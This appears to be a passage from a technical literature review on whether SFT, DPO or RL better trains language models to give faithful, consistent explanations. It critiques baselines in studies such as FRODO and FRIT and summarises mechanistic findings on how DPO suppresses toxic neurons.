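Sun and colleagues list DPO's settings, including five passes through the data and a β of 0.1, but not SFT's learning rate or number of passes, which leaves some doubt about how well the two methods were matched. Their confidence intervals, which come from resampling the test questions, don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. A thesis from November 2026 repeats this study, so it is not separate evidence.

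### Large gains without a matched baseline

Zhao and Daumé report much larger improvements from DPO, between 43% and 292% on their PEX measure, over models that they call the SFT baseline. That baseline never learned to imitate a consistent explanation. Its training examples were reviews labeled "truthful" or "deceptive", and the loss covered only the labels:

L = − Σ log p(label | review)

The resulting models were also the starting point for DPO, so the experiment compares a model before and after training on explanations rather than two ways of training on them.

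For DPO, they sampled 80 explanations of each prediction and drew eight pairs from the top and bottom of the ranking. On the TripAdvisor reviews, they kept only pairs in which one explanation supported the prediction (a score above zero) and the other counted against it (a score below zero), to avoid training on two bad explanations. They dropped this rule for the Amazon reviews because many explanations of "deceptive" predictions had low scores.

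The gains were also large in absolute terms, with average PEX scores rising by 1.8 to 6.6 points across three models and two sets of reviews. A gain of 1.8 means the explanations multiply the odds of the predicted label by a factor six times as large as before.

Percentages are misleading here because many of the scores started below zero. After DPO, the average score of Mistral-7B's explanations of TripAdvisor reviews was still negative, so they tended to count against its predictions. Even the best explanations it had sampled for training averaged −2.1. The model had sampled hardly any consistent explanations, so DPO could only teach it to prefer the less inconsistent ones. A method that writes better examples, like the rewriting in Counterfactual Simulation Training, would be more useful in such a case.

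The baseline may also have been unusually weak. It was trained on labels alone, with 20 passes over only 960 TripAdvisor reviews or 1,200 Amazon ones, which could have damaged its ability to explain. DPO may have repaired some of that damage. SFT on the same top-ranked explanations might have done so too, but Zhao and Daumé did not try it.

*FRIT* (Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues, 2025) had no imitation baseline. Its method tests each step in a chain of thought by replacing it with an unrelated fact, written in the same style, and letting the model continue. If the answer changes, the step mattered. If a step did not matter, the method deletes it and everything after it, then has the model write a new continuation until it reaches the same answer. Every step in the resulting chain should affect the answer.

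This chain is the chosen text for DPO. The rejected text is the original chain with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact. This fault is much more obvious than the one the method is meant to correct. A model rarely inserts a random fact into its reasoning, but it often writes plausible steps that it doesn't use. A model trained with DPO could learn to avoid irrelevant facts and still write unused steps.

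The share of steps that mattered rose only slightly. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 63.2% to 66.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.8 to 1.5 points on two other sets. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, it went from 32.9% to 33.6%, with standard errors of 2.6 and 5.0 points, so there is no evidence of a change. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose more, from 35.0% to 42.6%, although both texts in each training pair gave the same final answer. Imitation training on the chosen chains alone might have raised accuracy by as much.

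To keep the labels up to date, Swaroop and colleagues trained in three rounds of 480 questions and made new pairs at the start of each round. They did not compare this with keeping the same pairs throughout, so its effect is unknown.

*FoCus*, by contrast, tests fine-tuning on faithful reasoning but has no arm with negative examples. The method lists the conditions given in a problem and generates reasoning that refers to them. Fine-tuning on this reasoning raised average faithfulness by up to 23% for DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 31% for Nemotron-7B, compared with the original models and with prompting. If the fine-tuning was ordinary SFT, good examples alone were enough to improve faithfulness substantially, at least on that measure. The reasoning also had a new structure, which should be easier to imitate than a slight difference between two ordinary samples.

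### Teaching a model to use its reasoning

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating the effects of different losses. Its system, FRODO, is meant to make the answer depend on the reasoning. One small model writes the reasoning, and another reads it and answers.

One of the test questions used by Paul and colleagues is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. In the correct reasoning, Poseidon rules the sea and Vulcan rules fire. In the counterfactual reasoning, which was written for a different question, Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea. A model that relies on the reasoning it reads should change its answer when the counterfactual reasoning replaces the correct reasoning. Paul and colleagues score this as the resulting fall in accuracy, so a higher score is better.

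FRODO's baseline uses SFT on correct reasoning from GPT-3 to train one model to write reasoning, and trains a second model to answer from it. FRODO adds counterfactual reasoning to the data and changes how both models are trained. The reasoning model is trained with SFT and then DPO, with correct reasoning as the chosen text and counterfactual or irrelevant reasoning as the rejected text. The answering model is trained with two additional losses.

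The first of these is

L = − log p(other answer | question, counterfactual reasoning)

The loss that Paul and colleagues call counterfactual is ordinary imitation. It trains the model to give a different answer when the reasoning supports one, and it lowers the probability of other outputs only through the softmax. The other loss is a ranking loss, which trains the model to score the correct answer higher after correct reasoning than after counterfactual reasoning. The correct answer following counterfactual reasoning is therefore a negative example.

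Paul and colleagues removed each loss in turn, using a model with three billion parameters and two sets of questions:

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct reasoning | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| Full FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the ranking loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

Removing the counterfactual loss hurt performance more than removing the ranking loss on both sets. On QuaRel, removing the counterfactual loss dropped the score slightly below the SFT baseline. The model benefited most from new examples to imitate, which showed it how to respond when the reasoning leads to a different answer.

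The ranking loss still contributed 3.7 points on StrategyQA and 0.6 on QuaRel. This is better evidence about negative examples than the comparison between FRODO and its baseline, because the model still trained on counterfactual reasoning and lacked only a contrastive loss. But it concerns how much a model relies on reasoning it reads, which is narrower than whether a model's own explanation is faithful.

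The evidence for DPO in the writing model is weaker. Removing DPO lowered accuracy by about two points on average across four sets of questions. Paul and colleagues also checked 100 pieces of reasoning by hand. On QuaRel, they judged 77% relevant after DPO and 74% after SFT, and on OpenBookQA the figures were 59% and 54%. With only 100 examples, such differences could easily be due to chance.

### How well each study isolates the negative examples

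| Study | Imitation or baseline arm | Arm with negative examples | Main result | Does it isolate the negative examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admoni and colleagues | SFT on the best of five explanations | DPO on the same explanation against the worst | Rank correlation (times 100) of 18.2 before training, 10.7 after SFT, 20.6 after DPO | Partly. The good examples match, but only DPO had a brake on drift |
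| Sun and colleagues | SFT on the best of 40 chains of thought | DPO on the same chain against the worst | Average gain of 0.013 for SFT and 0.020 for DPO | Partly. The good examples match, but SFT's settings are not listed |
| Zhao and Daumé | SFT on answer labels | DPO on consistent against inconsistent explanations | PEX up by 1.8 to 6.6 points | No. The baseline imitated no explanations |
| Paul and colleagues | SFT on correct reasoning | Counterfactual reasoning, DPO and two extra losses | Reliance on reasoning up from 32.2 to 39.9 and from 29.2 to 31.2 | Only for the ranking loss, worth 3.7 and 0.6 points |
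| Swaroop and colleagues | Original model | DPO on repaired against corrupted reasoning | Steps that matter on GSM8K up by 3.4 points for Mistral and 0.7 for Qwen | No. There was no imitation arm |
| *FoCus* | Fine-tuning on structured reasoning | None | Faithfulness up by as much as 31% | No. There was no arm with negative examples |

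## Does the gain come from bad examples or from the model's own samples?

RL usually differs from SFT in three ways at once. It penalizes bad outputs, it trains the model on texts that the model has written itself, and it uses a score to tell good texts from bad ones. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't show which difference produced a gain. Other methods have some of these features but not all of them:

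| Method | Penalizes bad outputs | Who writes the texts | What separates good from bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert examples | No | A person or another model | The choice of expert |
| SFT on the model's best samples | No | The model | A score |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Yes | The model or others, before training | A score or human choices |
| GRPO | Yes | The model, throughout training | A score |

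Admoni and colleagues and Sun and colleagues each compared SFT and DPO on the same samples and scores. The two methods differed mainly in the penalty on bad examples and in how far the loss let the model drift. Neither study tested whether the samples had to come from the model being trained. Most experiments that vary these features separately use mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer.

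### What the score contributes

Training a model to copy all of its own samples has no effect on average, and neither does penalizing all of them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved a version of this for SPIN, a method that treats an expert's text as the chosen output and the model's own current sample as the rejected one, however good that sample is. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is identical to that of SFT on the expert's text. The rejected samples contribute nothing on average because no score was used to select bad ones.

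A score breaks this symmetry, and in practice penalizing wrong answers can give very different results from rewarding right ones, even with fresh samples. Rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones train the model only on its successes, while rewards of 0 and −1 train it only on its failures. Both should at first push the model in the same direction, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average gradient.

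### Only right answers or only wrong ones

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, write eight solutions to each of 7,500 problems. One copy of the model trained only on its right solutions and another only on its wrong ones, with new solutions throughout training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If n attempts at a problem include c right answers, the estimate for that problem is

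pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 2 right answers in 8 attempts, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.79. These are the results in percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the 2025 AIME, a harder contest:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
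| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The copy that never trained on a right answer did about as well on its first attempt as the others. The copy that trained only on right answers gave less varied answers, and the untrained model did better than it on MATH when each had four or more attempts. MATH is better evidence than the AIME, which has only 30 problems, so 53.3% and 43.3% are a difference of three problems (16 and 13).

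The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, whose reasoning mode the researchers switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the reasoning mode on. Training on right answers did not improve its accuracy.

Small samples can explain the loss of variety. Suppose "wind" and "breeze" are equally good next words, each with a probability of 0.5. If the model samples "wind", an SFT step of size 1 raises its probability to 0.73, which makes the model more likely to sample and copy "wind" again. Neither word becomes more likely on average over many runs, but each run drifts toward one of them. Training on failures doesn't change either word's probability because neither is wrong. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about problems the model has mastered, where penalties stop but imitation continues.

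Sampling from the model also weakens the penalty on unlikely bad tokens, because they rarely appear in the samples. For a token with a probability p of 0.001, the average push on its score is p(1 − p), or about 0.001, while a reversed SFT step, like the one that causes squeezing in DPO, would push by 0.999. The effect of negative examples therefore depends on where they come from, because sampling them fresh from the model removes one of their main dangers.

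After hundreds of updates, the copy trained only by penalizing wrong answers got noticeably worse, while the one that also trained on right answers at a tenth of the weight did not. Zhu and colleagues also caution that they mainly tested Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics. When such a model stops giving one wrong answer, the answer it gives instead is often right.

### How far successes go on their own

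*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with RAFT, a form of rejection sampling. In RAFT, the model writes four solutions to each problem, trains on the correct ones, and repeats this with new problems. The paper also tests RAFT++, which corrects for how much the model has changed since it wrote the solutions and clips updates that would change the model too much.

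RAFT++, which uses no negative examples, reached an average accuracy of 56.1% on three tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 27.6% and 28.4%. RAFT++ learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, once its outputs had lost much of their variety. When the researchers let it raise a token's probability by up to 28% per round instead of 20%, the Llama model kept more variety and did better late in training. So a method without negative examples can recover some of the variety that penalties would have preserved.

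Some penalties did harm. A plain policy gradient that rewarded right answers with 1 and wrong ones with −1 reached only 24.2% on Llama, less than RAFT++. The biggest improvement came from dropping problems on which all four sampled solutions were wrong. On those problems, training lowers the probability of every sample but has no right answer to make more likely, so much of the probability can go to other wrong answers. GRPO ignores these problems, and Xiong and colleagues think this explains most of its lead over the plain method. Zhu and colleagues got good results from penalties alone, but their model started much stronger than Llama, which averaged 13.1% before training.

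Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a larger role for failures. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, uses a likelihood loss as SFT does but also applies it to wrong answers. If a model answers a question correctly with probability r, its output distribution is a mixture:

p_old = r p⁺ + (1 − r) p⁻

Here p⁺ is the distribution of its right answers and p⁻ that of its wrong ones. The researchers can compute p_old and estimate r, so any guess at p⁺ implies a guess at p⁻. Fitting the implied p⁻ to the observed wrong answers therefore trains p⁺, which is the model they want. If R is a wrong answer's new probability divided by its old one, the loss for that answer is

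−log( (1 − rR) / (1 − r) )

With r at 0.25, the loss starts at zero, rises to 0.18 if the wrong answer becomes 1.5 times as probable, and falls to −0.29 if the wrong answer's probability drops to zero. Suppressing one failure can therefore lower the loss by only a limited amount, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected text becomes less probable. When the samples come from the current model and questions are suitably weighted, the supervised loss has the same gradient as GRPO's. A supervised method can thus do what GRPO does once it also trains on failures.

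The three studies used different tests, so their accuracies aren't comparable, but the share of the gain that training on right answers achieved by itself is:

| Study, model and method | Before | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH | 63.2 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 83% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT | 23.6 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 88% |
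| The same model, RAFT++ | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 99% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, RAFT | 13.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 84% |
| The same model, RAFT++ | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 95% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 83% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 78% |

The last column uses GRPO as the full method for the first two studies and negative-aware fine-tuning for the third.

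Right and wrong answers largely substitute for each other in training, as the argument about average gradients predicts. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training on wrong answers alone achieved 95% of GRPO's first-attempt gain on MATH, and training on right answers alone achieved 83%. Because these shares add up to far more than 100%, crediting failures with only the gain left over from successes can understate what failures achieve alone. Chen and colleagues divide the gain this way when they attribute 80% to successes and 20% to failures.

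RAFT++ adds a correction for stale samples and clipping of large updates to RAFT. On Qwen, these changes closed 3.8 of the 4 points between imitation and GRPO without any bad examples. The clipping was essential, because the correction alone did worse than plain RAFT. This result is relevant to the explanations in Admoni and colleagues' study, where DPO strongly limited drift and SFT did not limit it at all. SFT on explanations might similarly stop doing harm if its drift were limited. But correct solutions in mathematics also carry more information than top-ranked explanations. A program can verify that a solution is right, while the best of five explanations may be only slightly better than the rest, or may rank first because of noise.

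The loss of variety matters less for explanations than for mathematics. A user normally reads one explanation, so getting a good one somewhere in 256 attempts has little practical value. Variety still matters during training, because RL can only reinforce good explanations if the model sometimes writes them.

### Finding the step that went wrong

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) makes the most striking claim for negative examples. The researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, then used SFT to train two seven-billion-parameter models on them. The fine-tuned models then wrote their own solutions. Training on the correct ones helped about as much as doubling the number of problems, while a method that also used incorrect ones helped as much as increasing the number eightfold.

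Training on eight times as much SFT data cuts errors by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. These figures follow from the paper's fitted trend for SFT, in which the error rate is proportional to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the amount of data.

Training a model to copy more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it increased errors. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. In one solution about saving for a wallet, the model had to double $15 but wrote a garbled line that included 30 times 30. The checker tests only the final answer, so such solutions pass and SFT copies their spurious steps too. To test this explanation, the researchers inserted more spurious steps into correct solutions. A model trained on the altered solutions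 did worse than the model that had supplied the originals.

Adding wrong solutions did not automatically fix this. Ordinary DPO did no better than the original SFT. It contrasts whole right and wrong solutions, so it rewards any spurious steps in the right one and penalizes any good steps in the wrong one.

In the method that worked, researchers look for the step where a solution goes wrong. They have the model write several continuations after each step and use them to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from there. A step's advantage is the change in that chance. If the chance is 0.7 after step two and 0.1 after step three, step three has an advantage of −0.6. The rejected text is the wrong solution cut off at the step with the lowest chance of success, and the chosen text is a right solution. DPO on these pairs produced the eightfold gain.

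The eightfold figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of negative examples alone. The successful method trained on bad solutions but also used a much finer score, which took many extra samples to compute. Ordinary DPO trained on bad solutions without that score and produced no gain.

DPO on whole solutions also showed little or no advantage over imitation in other mathematics tests. Even with new pairs in every round, it averaged 48.8% in Xiong and colleagues' tests, below the 52.3% of plain RAFT. In Chen and colleagues' tests it reached 48.9%, against 48.3% for training on right answers. So where DPO beats imitation on explanations, the reason is probably not that pairs are generally better than good examples.

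*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, a 2026 paper on wrong answers with plausible reasoning, cites two further findings. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, which fits Winston's experience with arches. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to copy wrong reasoning can improve its performance on other kinds of problems, possibly because most of the steps in a wrong solution are sound.

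Like a check of the final answer, an explanation's consistency score doesn't show which sentences deserve credit or blame. Swaroop and colleagues' method, which tests whether each reasoning step affects the answer, could supply labels for individual steps.

### Who wrote the samples, and when

"Own samples" can refer to who wrote a text or to how recently the model wrote it. Setlur and colleagues tested the effect of authorship by training the same base model on solutions either from GPT-4 and Gemini or from a fine-tuned copy of the base model. Both sets covered the same problems, with one correct solution for each. Training on the copy's solutions gave consistently better results, by more than one percentage point, although GPT-4 and Gemini were far more capable.

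The paper attributes this to memorization. The base model already assigned higher probability to its copy's solutions, so it had less unfamiliar text to memorize. Familiar text also produces smaller SFT gradients, so training on it changes the model less. However, the solutions weren't purely the model's own, because the copy had first learned from GPT-4 and Gemini.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested how recent the samples need to be, and separately tested penalties. In some of their experiments, the goal was a certain length of reply. This let them control how far the goal lay from what the model already did:

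| Goal | Fresher samples | Penalty on rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Replies as short as possible, which the model rarely writes | Helped | DPO beat SFT on the preferred replies |
| Replies of average length, which the model often writes | Made little difference | DPO and SFT did about equally well |

The researchers varied how fresh the samples were by changing how many replies the model wrote before each set of updates. They tested penalties on a fixed dataset to separate their effect from that of freshness. In a toy problem with sequences of ten tokens, they added an unlikelihood-style penalty to a method that copied the best samples. This alone made it perform almost as well as a contrastive method, which suggests that the penalty accounted for much of the contrastive method's lead. Combining fresh samples with a contrastive loss worked best when the goal was far from where the model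 started, and made little difference when it was close.

If this carries over to explanations, the need for negative examples depends on how often the model already explains itself well. The need should be greater for a model that rarely admits to following a hint, and for Mistral-7B in Zhao and Daumé's experiment, which had hardly any consistent explanations to learn from. When ordinary sampling often produces a good explanation, imitation should do nearly as well as DPO, as it did on most of Sun and colleagues' measures. Tajwar and colleagues' account doesn't predict that imitation would do harm, so the fall that Admoni and colleagues observed needs another explanation, such as drift.

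*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) draws the broader conclusion in its title from two tasks. In one, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10; in testing, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. RL raised the model's success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the other task, the model learned to navigate a city with commands such as "northeast" and then had to use commands such as "slightly left". Its accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after RL and fell to 1.3% after SFT.

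The SFT model fell to 1.3%, far below what guessing among a few directions would give, so it probably kept using compass directions. This supports the claim that it memorized, but doesn't show why RL avoids memorization. The SFT and RL runs differed in who wrote the answers, in the reward and in the penalty, and the RL model could also revise its answers after feedback from a checker. Chu and colleagues also started RL from an SFT model, because SFT stabilizes the format of the answers.

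Later work disputes how fundamental the difference is. Negative-aware fine-tuning partly answers this paper, since it matched RL's accuracy with a supervised loss. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that a gap exists in models that process images, but proposes to close it by filtering the SFT data. If that works, the choice of training examples explains at least part of why imitation does poorly on new rules.

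### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues ask why RL from human preferences often does better in practice than training a language model directly on people's comparisons of texts. For RL, researchers first fit a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons, then have the language model write new texts for it to score. The new texts can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model learned only from the original comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

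Swamy and colleagues suggest that RL has an advantage over direct training because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. A simple checker takes less data to learn than a model that produces good answers. RL needs to search only among the models that would be best according to some simple checker, while direct training has to search among all models. Swamy and colleagues found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others they considered, including that RL merely stays closer to the original model.

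Explanation consistency is, in one respect, easier to check than to produce. Computing a PEX score takes only a fixed calculation, while writing an explanation that scores well requires finding reasons that actually support the answer. But the check is easy only for someone who can run the model. A reward model that only reads explanations would tend to reward plausible ones, even if they don't support the answer.

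Scoring a new explanation for consistency measures the model itself, so it adds information that the old explanations did not contain. This also resolves the puzzle about information, because RL can then have an advantage even if learning to check explanations would be as hard as learning to write them.

Pres and colleagues' experiments fit the hypothesis about checking reasonably well. SFT matched RL on new coins, where the researchers could write the right descriptions themselves. RL greatly improved the rules about risky requests, which a jury could check but nobody could write. The experiment on rules didn't include SFT, so we don't know whether SFT would have done as well there.

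An advantage in checking can't explain why DPO did better than SFT in Admoni and colleagues' study. Both methods used explanations that the same score had already ranked, and neither searched for new ones during training.

### An experiment that would separate the causes for explanations

Tajwar and colleagues' approach would also work for explanations. One model answers a set of questions. Both this model (the learner) and another model then write explanations of the learner's answers, and researchers score every explanation by measuring the learner. PEX suits this purpose because it can score any text, whoever wrote it. The experiment needs six arms:

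| Source of the explanations | Good explanations only | Good and bad explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Another model, before training | A | B |
| The learner, before training | C | D |
| The learner, again in each round of training | E | F |

Admoni and colleagues and Sun and colleagues ran versions of C and D, but with different losses. To isolate the penalty, all six arms should use one loss, for instance

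L = −log p(y⁺) − λ log(1 − p̄(y⁻)) + γ KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the good and bad explanations and p̄ is the average token probability from the section on unlikelihood. Setting λ to zero gives the arms without bad explanations. Every arm keeps the same γ, so imitation gets the brake that it lacked against DPO.

The good explanations from the two authors should have similar scores and lengths. Otherwise the comparison would repeat the problem in Irpan and colleagues' study, where the older examples also came from a weaker model. Besides SFT on a randomly chosen explanation, a useful control would be SFT on the two best explanations, so that the imitation arm trains on as many texts as the arm with pairs. Another arm could keep the learner's old explanations but rescore them each round, to separate the effect of old texts from the effect of old scores.

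After training, each model would write new explanations, and the researchers would score them on that same model with both PEX and a measure not used in training, such as simulator accuracy. They would also need several runs per arm. If runs of the same arm have a standard deviation of one point, then with five runs per arm the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 0.63 points, which is small enough to detect a two-point difference.

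Comparing columns within each row would measure the effect of the penalty, and comparing rows would measure the effect of the source. The results from mathematics suggest that the columns should differ least in the bottom row, where successes and failures push the model in roughly the same direction and new samples keep the good examples up to date. If D beat C by a wide margin but F barely beat E, the bad explanations would mainly have been making up for stale samples. If F still clearly beat E with the same brake in both arms, that would be much stronger evidence that the model needs to see bad explanations.

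## What does each method change inside the model?

Comparing outputs can show that a model's explanations became more consistent, but not what training changed inside the model. The model may now make decisions differently, describe them differently, or base its descriptions more closely on whatever caused them. To find out, researchers can compare the model's weights and internal activity before and after training. Most studies of this kind concern toxic language, mathematics or toy problems, so they provide only indirect evidence about explanations.

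A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, its running internal state, and each layer reads this state and adds to it. Many of the additions come from neurons. A neuron compares the state x with a stored pattern k and becomes active to a degree a that depends on how well the two match. It then adds its output vector v to the state, multiplied by a:

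a = f(x · k), new state = x + a v

Every token in the vocabulary has a vector e, and its score is h · e, where h is the model's state after the last layer. Researchers train simple classifiers called probes to read a property, such as whether a text is toxic, from the internal state.

### The direction of a training step

Because the scores depend linearly on h, the gradients of the four losses show which way one training step pushes the final state. For a single token position, with c as the good token and b as the bad one, the pushes are:

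| Method | Push on the final state |
|---|---|
| SFT on c | (1 − p_c) × (e_c − average of the other tokens) |
| Unlikelihood penalty on b | p_b × (average of the other tokens − e_b) |
| DPO with c over b | β σ(−margin) × (e_c − e_b) |
| RL, averaged over samples | Σ pₖ (rₖ − average reward) eₖ |

The averages weight each token's vector by its probability. Under DPO, the direction of the change depends only on the two tokens in the pair, while under the other methods it also depends on the other tokens the model might have written.

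The methods can still move the state in the same direction. In the earlier example, "Never" was at 2 on a dimension for negativity, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. Along this dimension, an SFT step on "No" moves the state by −0.05 and a penalty on "Never" moves it by −0.17. An average RL step that rewards only "No" moves it by −0.04, and a first DPO step with β = 0.1 moves it by −0.05. All four lower negativity, so a researcher who found such a shift could not tell which method caused it.

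### What imitation leaves in place

Fine-tuning can hide an old ability without removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small models they had trained from scratch, so they knew what each model could do. One model had learned to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which "b" always occurred once more than "a". The model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one.

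The evidence suggests that fine-tuning left the model's ability to count "a" largely intact and added a small part on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons brought back the model's ability to count "a" and weakened its ability to count "b". A probe could also still read the number of "a"s from the internal state. The result depended on the learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, the probe recovered less of the old count when the model had rarely practiced counting "b" before fine-tuning.

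They also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. With the most effective of three procedures, at the higher learning rate, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share rose back to 56%. A model that had never seen twists in its original training also started at 12%, but the same training raised it to only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write twists.

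These models were tiny, and the counting task was built to reward a shortcut. If the result also holds for explanations, SFT on good explanations could leave a model's old way of explaining intact, and later training could easily bring it back.

### How DPO reduces toxic text

DPO can also suppress a behavior without removing the parts that produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, an old OpenAI model with 24 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. They trained a probe that recognized toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these neurons promoted insults or swearwords. Subtracting one such vector from the state near the end of the network lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the neurons affect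 what the model writes.

The researchers then ran DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, which lowered toxicity to 0.208. The toxic neurons' patterns and output vectors hardly changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between their values before and after training. But these neurons became less active because earlier layers now moved the internal state away from the patterns that trigger them.

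Many tiny changes produced this shift. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activity rather than zero. Suppose 2,000 inactive neurons each have an activity of −0.05, and training moves each neuron's output vector by −0.01 along the same direction. Each neuron contributes (−0.05) × (−0.01) = 0.0005, and together they move the state by 1 in that direction. No single neuron has changed much, and the model's other abilities are largely unaffected.

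To check this account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the stored patterns of seven toxic neurons by ten to make the neurons respond more strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while the model's perplexity on ordinary text did not rise.

Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads its changes out because it penalizes moving away from the original model, whereas the fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues studied had no such penalty. But Lee and colleagues did not run SFT on the harmless continuations alone, and the two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast between them is not a comparison of SFT with DPO.

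The toxic neurons turned out to explain only a small part of the effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on four models. They took each model as it was before DPO and set chosen neurons to the average activity they had after DPO, a technique called activation patching. These are the resulting toxicity scores, from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used:

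| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Only the 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that lowered toxicity patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Neurons pointing toward toxicity became less active, and neurons pointing away from it became more active. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons moved the state away from toxicity, while the others moved it closer. Patching only the neurons that moved it away leaves out this opposing effect, which may be why patching lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral.

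There is no reason to expect an unlikelihood penalty to remove the toxic neurons, even though it targets bad text directly, because the penalty fades once the model has learned to bypass them. Lee and colleagues mention the penalty as an option when researchers have only bad examples, but neither they nor Yang and colleagues looked inside a model trained with it.

The correction by Yang and colleagues suggests that researchers are unlikely to find a few neurons responsible for inconsistent explanations. Searching for them would also be harder than searching for toxicity neurons, because the labels for a faithfulness probe have to come from measuring the model being studied.

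### One push for every prompt?

DPO's effect could have a simple overall form even if it is spread over thousands of neurons. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO mostly adds the same vector to the final state whatever the prompt. They ran DPO on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, measured how the final state shifted on prompts not used in training, and averaged these shifts. Most of the shifts had a cosine similarity well above 0.9 with the average. Subtracting the average from the trained model's final state nearly restored the behavior the model had before DPO.

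Their theoretical argument starts from the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities, which is h · (e_c − e_b), so DPO pushes the state h along e_c − e_b. *MetaSteer* (2026) restricts this identity to a single next-token comparison after a shared prompt. Two whole explanations meet that condition only at the first token where they differ. The identity also gives a different direction for every pair of tokens, so it doesn't predict a common one. The evidence for a common direction is the measured similarity, but SFT might also produce that similarity if it changed the tone of every reply.

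Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave but not what to believe. Their experiments measured preferences, toxicity and truthfulness in the model's output. A reversible shift shows that one direction controls much of the change in behavior, but this result is compatible with several views of what the model believes.

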